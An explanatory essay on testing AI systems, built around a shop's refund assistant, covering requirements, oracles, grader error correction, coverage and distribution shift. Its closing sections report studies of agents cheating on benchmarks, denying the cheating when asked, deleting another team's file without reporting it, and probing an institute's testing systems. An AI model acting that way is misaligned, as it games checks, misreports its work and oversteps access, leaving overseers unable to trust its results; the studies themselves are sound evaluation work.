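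On one view, training a model is like the work of a requirements engineer, who interviews people, finds that their wishes conflict, and generalises from what they said to a description of what the software should do. Training also generalises, from data to a model, so on this view the model is more like a set of requirements than like code. The program that runs the model is ordinary software, and engineers can verify it in the usual way. They still have to judge whether the model fits the need well enough to be useful.

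For the shop, this changes what a failed test means. One wrong date from the refund function proves that the code is wrong, but after one wrong reply from the assistant, the shop still needs to find out how often such replies occur and how serious their consequences are. It should also ask where its examples came from. If they all came from website orders, they may miss the needs of people who buy by telephone, just as a conventional specification may miss the needs of a department that nobody interviewed.

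Kästner acknowledges a weak point in the comparison. A shop owner can read a requirements document and object to a line in it, but can't do that with a model's weights. Treating the model as the specification is also risky, because whatever it did would then count as right. Unlike the cancer program, the refund assistant mostly handles cases for which the shop has a rule, so the shop can still verify the assistant's behaviour in those cases.

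### Whether one wrong answer is a bug

Kästner recommends avoiding the term "model bug". Developers expect a model to make some mistakes, and one that is right 90% of the time may be good enough for its purpose, so a single mistake is no reason to reject it.

In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) define a bug as any behaviour that is inconsistent with the specification. They argue that developers can list properties a model must have even when they can't list every right answer. For example, a classifier must not change its label for a picture because of changes too small to see. A network that calls a sloth a race car after such a change has a bug by their definition, whatever its average accuracy. They also describe agents that matched human performance at navigating mazes on average, yet failed completely on some surprisingly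 simple ones. Treating those failures as an acceptable error rate would have hidden a pattern worth investigating. But Kohli and colleagues concede that correct behaviour is often hard to state precisely.

These positions can be reconciled because they suit different cases. If the shop has decided that a customer's name must not affect a refund, a single pair of requests that differ only in the name but get different outcomes is enough to reveal a bug. If a customer's message is so unclear that two members of staff would read it differently, a wrong guess is better counted towards an error rate than treated as a bug.

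Sometimes the assistant follows the rule but the rule is wrong, as when the assistant refuses a refund for the crushed parcel on day 35. In *spec bugs*, a set of slides on testing autonomous systems, Hollander (2025) uses the term "spec bug" for "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want". People may also disagree about what they want. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, what counts as a bug depends on who has the power to decide. The shop's accountant may see a refund on day 31 as an error, while the help desk manager sees it as good service.

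### A partial specification for the refund assistant

The shop can't list the right reply to every message, but it can write down a good deal. D'Amour and colleagues recommend explicit statements of expected behaviour that a test could show to be false. According to *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026), engineers still lack a systematic process for working out such requirements, so the shop has to improvise. Its first version might look like this:

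| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Operating envelope | Messages in English about website orders under £200. One named version of the model, with tools to look up orders, pay refunds and pass cases to staff. |
| Rules for known cases | Day 30 counts, by the head-office calendar. Gifts bought in November or December qualify until 31 January. A parcel damaged in the post qualifies for 14 days after delivery. In all other cases, refuse from day 31 and offer a review by staff. |
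| Hard prohibitions | Never refund more than the price paid, refund an order twice, send money to a different card, or reveal another customer's order. |
| Required rates | The right decision for at least 99% of ordinary requests, 97% of gifts and 97% of damaged parcels, measured separately. |
| Invariances | Spelling, anger and the customer's name do not change the decision. A later request date never turns a refusal into a refund. |
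| Severity classes | Critical: breaking a prohibition. Serious: refusing an eligible customer or paying an ineligible one. Minor: a right decision with a confusing explanation. |
| Refusing and escalating | Pass the case to staff if the order can't be found, the item broke in use, or the customer mentions an injury. Decline to give legal or medical advice. |

The customer with the boots is referred to a member of staff because the sole has split, which nobody could have worked out from the original sentence about 30 days. The angry customer on day 31 is refused and offered a review, as a polite customer would be.

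The shop measures gifts separately because an overall average can hide errors on them. If gifts make up 2% of requests, an assistant that gets every gift wrong can still be right 98% of the time. The shop also needs severity classes, because a single failure rate would count 30 payments to strangers the same as 30 confusing explanations. It chooses the acceptable failure rates itself. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes the thresholds now in use for agents as project-by-project judgements with no formal standard behind them.

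Some entries come from thinking about harm rather than about refunds. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) lists six categories of risk. One is advice outside a system's declared purpose, even when the advice is technically correct, and Zhou recommends designing systems to refuse or redirect such requests. Another is unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people, which is why the customer's name appears among the invariances.

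The shop should select which requirements from the table to put in the prompt rather than paste them all. Yang and colleagues got better results from a program that made this selection and left out many requirements the model already met. On average, it raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. They advise developers to keep testing every requirement, including those not stated in the prompt, whenever the prompt or the model changes. Checking whether a reply meets a requirement is a separate problem, and it is much harder for some requirements, such as a clear explanation, than for others.

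The table will also have gaps. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* links disagreement between models to unclear rules, which suggests a way to find some of these gaps. The shop could give several models the same instructions and the same few hundred messages, then read the messages on which the models disagree. Some disagreements will be mistakes by one model, but others will expose questions that only the shop can answer, such as whether a parcel that never arrived counts as damaged.

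## Judging an output when there is no single right answer

Once the shop has written down its requirements, it still needs a way to tell whether a particular reply meets them. Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models existed. They call a dependable way to judge an output an oracle, and the lack of one is now known as the oracle problem. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-testable Programs* described software for which testers have no oracle, or could get one only with impractical effort. Some programs compute an answer that nobody knows, and others produce more output than anyone can check. Weyuker also warned of testers who think they know the right answer but have misunderstood the problem.

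An ordinary request to the refund assistant has one right decision, but the assistant can express that decision in many acceptable ways. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* points out that what is acceptable can also depend on the reader. If the shop compared every reply with one stored ideal, most good replies would fail. Testers therefore use substitute checks, each of which tests something narrower than whether the whole reply is right.

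### Labelled answers

The shop can store decisions instead of replies. Two staff members might read 500 old messages and label each one "refund", "refuse" or "pass to staff", and a program can compare the assistant's decisions with those labels. This catches a wrong decision on any of the 500 messages, but not a rude or confusing explanation. Every new label also takes staff time.

Sometimes a program can compute the labels. If the shop invents the orders behind its test messages, it knows the dates, and the two-line refund function gives the right decision for each ordinary purchase. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) used a more powerful version of this method to test language models that explain another system's choices. They built the tests from seven small simulated worlds, including a river-crossing puzzle. A model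 checker, which is a program that works through every reachable state, computed the exact chance of success after each possible action. This let them mark a language model's claim about the best action as right or wrong. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests, a mid-size model passed 70%, and a model with a billion parameters did worse than guessing. The method needs a complete formal description of the world, and the shop has one for its date rule but not for cases such as a split sole.

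Labels can also be wrong, which is Weyuker's case of the mistaken tester. τ-bench is a well-studied example. It is a set of tests from the company Sierra in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and changes records in a database. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared its answer keys with its policies. In one airline task, the key included a $150 certificate for a passenger whose flight was delayed. The policy allows this only after the passenger changes or cancels the booking, and this passenger wanted to do neither, so an agent that followed the policy failed the test. In another task, the key accepted only one of several valid sequences for the same updates.

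Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that the audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and they dropped those tasks from their own experiments. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe a separate audit in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They completed it before learning of the first and found errors in 25 tasks.

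The errors affected the ranking of models as well as their scores. On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 (45.3%) came last of the three models that Cuadron and colleagues tested, behind Qwen3-Thinking (49.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (51.3%). On their corrected version, GPT-5 came first (78.9%), ahead of Claude (72.1%) and Qwen (58.5%). The original gaps were small enough to be chance, but a team that chose a model by those scores would have picked Claude over GPT-5, which did better on the corrected tasks.

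Kirgis and colleagues used a stricter measure, pass^5, which is the probability that an agent succeeds on all five independent attempts at a task. Its average over 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they removed the flawed tasks. Removing hard tasks raises any average, and they had begun their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed. Still, the two figures imply that agents passed a flawed task on all five attempts only about 2% of the time, as one would expect if the answer key marked right answers as wrong.

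Newer tests need the same scrutiny. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of customer-service tests with emotional customers, reviewers read all 580 tasks by hand and found 101 that needed correction before use.

### Checks on part of an output

A program can check part of an output without knowing the whole right answer. For example, it can confirm that the assistant never refunded more than the price paid and that the money went back to the original card. Such checks need only a rule and access to the order records, and running them on a million messages takes very little computation. Any failure they find is a definite fault. However, they miss everything the rules leave out, so an assistant that refused every customer a refund would pass both checks.

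A tester can cover more by comparing the database after a run with the state that the correct actions would have left. *Veritas* (2026) tested this check on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by running slightly wrong versions of the correct actions. It found tasks on which the check caught, on average, only 53% of these near-misses. In 24 airline tasks the correct actions change nothing in the database, so a run in which the agent did nothing would also pass. When the shop tests a refusal, it therefore also has to check that the agent replied to the customer and refused the request.

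### A second system for comparison

Differential testing gives two systems the same input and treats any disagreement as a possible fault. Weyuker recommended a version in which a second program is written independently from the same specification. The method needs no labels and catches mistakes that only one system makes, but it doesn't show which system is wrong and misses any mistake they share.

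Language models share many errors. In *Taxi* (2026), four agents built on models from three companies judged whether 2,737 automatic warnings about source code were real or false alarms. All four were wrong about 574 of them, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. Only two verdicts were possible, so whenever all four agents were wrong, they gave the same verdict. A differential test, which looks for disagreement, would therefore have missed errors on about a fifth of the warnings. Nearly half of the shared errors came from a single code repository. Without that repository, all four agents were still wrong together 4.8 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

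Agreement among several models on a refund decision is weak evidence that the decision is right, and weaker still if the models have a common origin. Mughal and Bilal (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* that an independently developed reference program deserves the most trust, and that agreement among several programs written by the same model deserves the least.

### Metamorphic relations

In 1998, T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed comparing a system's outputs with each other instead of with a known answer. A tester who doesn't know the square of a long number still knows that the negative of that number has the same square. A rule like this, called a metamorphic relation, states how an output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, stresses that someone has to write the relation only once,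 and a program can then apply it to any number of inputs without labels.

Suppose a customer writes, "I bought a kettle 20 days ago and I don't want it. Can I have my money back?" The tester makes two altered copies. One says, "Changed my mind about the kettle I got 20 days ago, how do I get a refund?" and the decision must stay the same. The other moves the purchase to 40 days ago, in both the message and the order record, and the decision must change from a refund to a refusal. The table shows how four assistants would do.

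| How the assistant behaves | Original, day 20 | Reworded, day 20 | Moved to day 40 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the 30-day rule | Refund | Refund | Refuse | Passes both |
| Refuses anyone who "changed my mind" | Refund | Refuse | Refuse | Fails the rewording |
| Refunds everyone | Refund | Refund | Refund | Fails the date change |
| Applies a 35-day limit | Refund | Refund | Refuse | Passes both |

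The assistant with the 35-day limit passes because a metamorphic test checks only whether the answers are consistent with each other. Moving the purchase from day 30 to day 31 would expose the error. The tester also has to know when a relation applies. A gift bought in December can still qualify on day 40, so including gifts in the date test would produce false alarms.

Random variation can also look like a failure. If the assistant grants a request nine times in ten, two runs on the same message will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The tester should therefore repeat the original message as well, and attribute only disagreement above that rate to the rewording.

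Terragni's group has run the largest trial of the method on language models. They collected 191 relations from earlier research on language processing, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes-2. The failure rate averaged 18% across the relations and reached 80% for some. The group checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real. If that share held throughout, roughly one test in nine exposed a real fault. The false alarms arose because an automatic rewording had changed the meaning, or because two different outputs were both acceptable. The shop can avoid most of the second kind by comparing decisions instead of whole replies.

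Those three models are old, but Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, giving each agent five rewordings of every task. Most of the agents coped well when tools failed or data arrived in a different format, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely, and the newest models were generally only modestly better. They measured this sensitivity by dividing accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals. Because the ratio compares averages, it can hide changes that cancel out, whereas a metamorphic test would count each one.

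### People as judges

Human reviewers can notice problems that nobody thought to write down, such as a correct refusal that sounds like an accusation. They need time, criteria and a record of what the assistant did, since a polite reply won't show that it looked up the wrong order. Reviewers also disagree, even when they have a written policy to work from. The two teams that audited τ-bench both had the policy, and they reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50 airline tasks. If each team had flagged about half the tasks at random, they would have agreed on about 25, so their agreement was well above chance but far from complete.

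### What a grader's score means

A grader, a language model that judges another system's output, can read thousands of replies that staff don't have time to read. It doesn't need a stored answer and can assess qualities that no simple rule captures, such as clarity. It can also examine an agent's recorded steps. Kirgis and colleagues used a grader to find cases in which a simulated customer persuaded an agent to break airline policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo broke policy this way about four times as often.

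Graders make mistakes, however, which distort the score. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, accepted right answers make up 76% of all replies and accepted wrong ones 8%, so the shop sees a success rate of 84%. If the true rate falls to 70%, these shares become 66.5% and 12%, and the shop sees 78.5%. The assistant now makes 50% more errors, but its score has dropped by only 5.5 points.

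The shop can undo the distortion if it knows the grader's error rates. Let t be the true success rate, a the share of right answers the grader accepts, and b the share of wrong answers it accepts. Then

```
reported rate = a × t + b × (1 − t)
              = b + (a − b) × t

so          t = (reported rate − b) / (a − b)
```

With the figures above, the formula gives (0.84 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.80. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who wanted to use an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

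*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect grader's raw score overstates low success rates and understates high ones. In this example, the switch happens at a true success rate of 88.9%. If the assistant met the shop's target of 99% for ordinary requests, its raw score would be about 94.5%, and even a perfect assistant would score only 95%.

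To find a and b, people have to label some replies that the grader has also judged. This adds uncertainty, which Lee and colleagues include in the variance of the corrected rate:

```
variance = [ p(1−p)/n + t² × a(1−a)/r + (1−t)² × b(1−b)/w ] / (a − b)²
```

Here p is the reported rate from n verdicts, and r and w are the numbers of answers that people labelled right and wrong. With 1,000 verdicts and 100 labelled answers of each kind, the shop's corrected rate is 80%, give or take about 8 points. The raw score's margin would have appeared to be about 2 points. A million more verdicts would narrow the corrected rate's margin only to about 7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Staff would have to read about 500 randomly chosen replies to find 100 wrong ones.

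### When the correction breaks

Statisticians call a − b Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Because the correction divides by J, a small J magnifies every error. At J = 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes ten points. The corrected rate can even be impossible. With the grader above, a lucky sample with a reported rate of 97% would give about 104%.

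Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for two graders on answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. The answers came from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
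| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The lowest value, 0.09, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In biology, both graders were also much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. This difference matters because the correction takes the least work when a team measures a and b once and reuses them for every system it tests. Lee and colleagues show that the corrected rate stays unbiased when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, but only if the grader's error rates stay the same.

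Suppose the shop installs a new version of its assistant that is right 70% of the time instead of 80%, but whose wrong answers are more fluent, so the grader accepts 60% of them instead of 40%. The grader would accept 84.5% of all answers, and the correction based on the old error rates would give an estimated success rate of 81%. The shop would conclude that the new version was slightly better. Fiedler found such a reversal in the biology data, where a comparison that reused one set of labels gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

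More capable graders also make many errors on hard judgements. Kirgis and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find the flawed τ-bench tasks, and treated their own manual audit as the right answer. GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 flawed tasks but also 12 of the 25 sound ones, a J value of 0.44. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the flawed tasks and 9 of the sound ones, a J value of 0.60. Newer models may do better, but a team can only find out by labelling some of its own cases.

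Fiedler's simulations favour a different method, PPI++, which starts from human labels on the system under test. Staff might label 200 of the new version's replies and work out the share that are right. They adjust this figure by some fraction of the difference between the grader's acceptance rate on all the replies and its rate on those 200. Since the same grader judges the same assistant in both groups, most of the grader's bias cancels. In the simulations the method stayed reliable when J was low or differed between systems, but it requires a fresh set of labels for every version.

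### Tests that a model writes

A language model can also write an oracle for other software, by reading a program and producing tests for it. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which language models write oracles or act as them, excluding research on testing language models themselves. They asked what evidence could be used to defend each verdict. In 35 studies it was mainly a written description of the intended behaviour, in 17 the existing code or its tests, and in another 17 only the model's own knowledge. Just over half of the studies, 42, used no specification, though Mughal and Bilal acknowledge that a few overlooked studies could reverse that majority.

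Few of these studies checked whether the oracles work. Only 13 planted faults in a program to see whether the oracle would catch them, while 52 compared the oracle with a known one. In 38 studies, the tests were too weak to catch the faults they should have caught.

Taking the code as the authority is risky when the code is wrong. Suppose a model writes tests for the refund function after the programmer has typed `<` instead of `<=`. One test may check that the function refuses a customer on day 30. The test passes, and it looks like evidence that the shop intended to refuse refunds that day. When someone later restores the missing `=`, the test fails, so the repair looks like a regression.

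Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, cite an earlier experiment in which generating tests from faulty code cut fault detection from 25% to about 14%. To study what happens to such tests over time, they planted small faults in 145 past changes to three open-source projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote regression tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault.

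Even those last figures are generous, because the experiment kept generated tests that failed on the code they were written for, and existing tools discard such tests. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that enforced a fault still did so. The experiment used planted faults, which may differ from real ones. It also assumed that nobody reviewed the tests before adding them, so a careful team should do better.

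The shop would make the same mistake if it saved its assistant's current replies as the expected answers for the next version. Every wrong refusal would become part of the standard, and a version that corrected it would fail the tests. If a model instead writes the tests from the shop's table of requirements, staff can check each expected answer against the rule it came from.

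## Choosing test cases that represent real use

The shop has a table of requirements and a way to judge replies, but it still has to decide which messages to test, because customers can word a request in more ways than anyone could try. Testers of conventional software face a milder version of this problem. The refund function accepts millions of pairs of dates, but testers pick a handful by reading the code.

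### Covering the code

A coverage criterion is a rule for deciding whether a set of tests has exercised enough of a program. Statement coverage, the weakest in common use, requires the tests to run every line at least once. Branch coverage requires every decision in the program to come out both ways. Suppose the programmer changes the refund function so that damaged parcels always qualify and nobody gets two refunds for one order:

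```
return (days <= 30 or damaged) and not refunded_before
```

One test covers the statement, and two can cover both outcomes. For example, one test could check that the shop refunds a damaged parcel on day 12, and the other that it refuses a refund for an undamaged parcel on day 40 that it has already refunded. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had typed `and` instead of `or`, even though the shop would then refuse refunds to every customer whose parcel arrived intact.

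For flight software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, the aviation standard DO-178C asks for more. Its criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision on its own. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | Within 30 days | Damaged | Refunded before | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | Refund |
| 2 | No | No | No | Refuse |
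| 3 | No | Yes | No | Refund |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the date, tests 2 and 3 only in the damage, and tests 1 and 4 only in the earlier refund. Test 1 exposes the mistyped `and`. A decision with n conditions usually needs about n + 1 tests, so ten conditions need about 11, while trying every combination would take 1,024. Even for ordinary code, tests that meet the criterion can miss errors. These four miss the `<` error unless one uses day 30, and no coverage figure can show that the programmer forgot to write a rule.

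A neural network gives this method almost nothing to work with. Each layer of a simple network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and replaces negative sums with zero. The whole calculation fits in two lines:

```
for W, b in layers:
    x = maximum(0, W @ x + b)
```

Here `W` and `b` hold the weights, and `@` multiplies and adds. Any input runs both lines. If an engineer replaced the trained weights with random numbers, the network's answers would be useless, but the same test would still report 100% coverage. The same applies to language models, although their layers are more elaborate.

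### Neuron coverage

A neuron is one of the sums that a layer computes, and it has something like a branch, because `maximum` returns either zero or a positive number. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues used this to define neuron coverage as the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran all the code in their networks but activated at most about a third of the neurons. Their program altered inputs both to activate more neurons and to make several networks trained for the same task give different outputs. It found thousands of errors, including a case where darkening a picture of a road made a driving network steer towards the guardrail.

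The errors were real, but the search for disagreement may have found them without the extra coverage. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, found no strong link between a test set's coverage and how many of its natural inputs a network got wrong. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared test sets generated with and without aiming for higher coverage. Aiming for higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less realistic inputs, and errors that fell on a narrower range of answers.

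Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization and Active Learning*, compared ways to choose which inputs people should label first. Picking the inputs on which the network's output probabilities were least decisive found errors more efficiently than neuron coverage did. One problem with neuron coverage is that a network's answer depends on which neurons are active together. A network with 1,000 neurons has up to 2^1000 such combinations, and a test set can activate every neuron while trying almost none of these combinations.

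### Why neighbouring inputs can behave differently

Testers can skip most inputs to the refund function because they know that day 13 will behave like day 12. Neural networks can respond differently to two inputs that look identical to a person. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The network labelled the original a panda with 58% confidence and the altered picture a gibbon with 99% confidence.

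They explained this with simple arithmetic. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,000 numbers that make up a picture, every weight is 0.01 in size, and nobody may change any number by more than 0.007. If each change has whichever sign raises the score, the changes add up:

```
150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 10.5
```

If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.03. A tester who adds random noise to pictures would therefore conclude that the network is stable, even though a different change of the same size would move the score nearly 400 times as far. Many real networks behave roughly like a plain sum over short distances.

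Ordinary differences in wording can also mislead the assistant, though most customers aren't trying to do so. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and saw one model's accuracy vary by up to 76 percentage points. That was a small model from 2023, but Rabanser and colleagues found the newest agents only modestly better at coping with rewording. Terragni recommends that a team write five to ten metamorphic relations for its own system and rerun them whenever the model or the prompt changes. Some failures will be false alarms, so a rise in the failure rate is more informative than its level.

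### What a proof can cover

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including those nobody thought to test. For an image classifier, the usual aim is to prove that every picture within a stated distance of a given picture gets the same label as that picture.

Programs called verifiers do this by calculating with ranges instead of single values. If a neuron computes `max(0, 2x − y)`, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier calculates these ranges layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the proof is complete. Often the ranges are too wide to give an answer, so the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases, for example by treating a neuron's zero and positive outputs separately, and repeats the calculation for each.

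The number of cases can double with each neuron. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They still proved useful properties of an experimental drone collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks with 300 neurons each.

Verifiers have improved a lot since then. Eight teams entered the 2025 round of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, and a program called α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year since 2021. Most of the competition's networks have between a few thousand and a few million weights. The largest, an image classifier, has about 138 million, and its problems allow only very limited changes to a picture.

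The model behind a refund assistant may have thousands of times as many weights, and size is only one obstacle. A verifier also needs an exact description of the region, such as "no pixel changes by more than 0.007", and nobody can write one for "every message that means the same as this one".

### Covering situations instead of code

The shop can instead list the situations its assistant has to handle. The table of requirements already includes some groups, such as ordinary purchases, gifts, damaged parcels and orders the assistant can't find. Each group needs enough test messages for the shop to measure the assistant's performance on it separately.

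Failures can also arise from combinations of conditions. For example, a request might involve an ordinary purchase, a gift or a damaged parcel, and might arrive before, on or after the last eligible day. The customer may be calm or angry, the spelling good or bad, and the order easy or hard to find. That makes 72 combinations, but nine well-chosen messages can include every possible pair of conditions. Researchers at the US standards agency NIST found in the early 2000s that none of the failures they studied in conventional programs needed more than six conditions at once, and that one or two were enough to trigger most of them. A language model's failures may well depend on more, so testing the nine messages is a quick way to avoid obvious gaps but does little beyond that.

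*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* suggests that tests of an agent cover its patterns of tool use, the contents of its memory and its effects on other systems. Teams seem to neglect some of this, since only 7% to 8% of the tests in open-source agent projects concern matters such as security, speed or recovery from a failed tool.

A test set built this way has plenty of unusual cases, which makes its overall score misleading. The shop has to weight each group by its share of real use, as in this invented example:

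| Group | Accuracy | Share of test set | Share of use, most months | Share of use, January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchases | 99% | 40% | 95% | 75% |
| Gifts | 90% | 30% | 2% | 20% |
| Damaged parcels | 80% | 30% | 3% | 5% |
| Overall accuracy | | 90.6% | 98.25% | 96.25% |

The surest way to match the proportions of real use is to draw test cases from it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about what a tool had done. The researchers used the results as forecasts and compared them with the rates they measured after release.

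Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Forecasts based on prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were correct in only seven. For GPT-5.4, the method beat a forecast of no change in only 11 of 20 categories, but it did so in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

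The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the test environment didn't quite match the real one.

Sampling in proportion to use also tends to miss rare disasters. As Williams and colleagues point out, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million. The shop therefore needs hand-picked tests for critical failures, such as sending money to a stranger, and should report those results separately.

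### When use changes

In the invented table, the error rate rises from 1.75% to 3.75% in January because more people are returning Christmas presents, although the assistant handles each kind of request as well as before. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it receives in use.

The shop can correct for a change in the mix of messages by applying new weights to its old results. This doesn't work if the messages within a group change, for instance because customers start asking their own AI assistants to write for them. The shop also can't reuse the old results if the right answers change. If members get 60 days instead of 30, for example, some of the stored answers become wrong.

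Real use can change faster than models do. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. But OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) includes the expected inputs in a system's operating envelope and treats test results as valid only while the envelope stays materially the same. In one example, a maintenance assistant finds an outdated procedure and presents it as current. A technician follows it and does the wrong thing, although no single component appears to have failed. Under this rule, a change to the prompt, model, tools or workflow requires retesting whatever it affects. A shop that updates only the returns page its assistant consults would have to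 retest the answers that depend on that page.

### Test answers that leak

A test set can also lose its value if the model saw the answers during training. Companies train language models on a large share of the public internet, where people publish and discuss test questions. A model that has memorised an answer may be unable to solve a new question of the same kind.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured how much leaked test problems inflate scores in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They wrote more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular public set of school maths problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems' text. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, so a leak doesn't always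 inflate a score much.

The shop's own messages are probably not on the internet, but the shop can still create a leak itself. If it rewords the assistant's instructions until all 500 test messages pass, or copies the failed messages into the prompt as examples, a perfect score shows only that the assistant can handle those 500. The shop needs to test the assistant on a separate set of messages that nobody uses while improving it.

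### Passing without doing the task

An agent can pass a test without having memorized the answers if it can find them during the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and had each of the 1,518 runs audited. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. For some models, the pass rate was as much as five times the rate without cheating. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found far less cheating, with figures ranging from 0.3% of all records to 3.4% of successful records.

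With the strictest instructions not to cheat, the models' rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under a stricter prompt than without one.

Engineers call this reward hacking, because training can encourage it. If a shortcut raises the training score as much as doing the task properly, training will reinforce the shortcut. Suppose the shop trains its assistant to close complaints, counting a complaint as closed when the customer stops writing. Replies that make customers give up would then score as well as replies that solve their problems.

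Models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. In results from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

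Because Gray Swan wrote the scenarios, the rates don't show how often these agents cheat in a shop. They do suggest that a team switching models should check again whether its tests reward the right thing, since a test that was adequate for an agent that rarely cheats could be nearly useless for one that cheats in half its runs.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is an unreliable check. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its detection program can miss cases. In one test, a setup mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and its attempts to access the institute's testing systems set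 off a security alert but did no damage.

### Models that recognise a test

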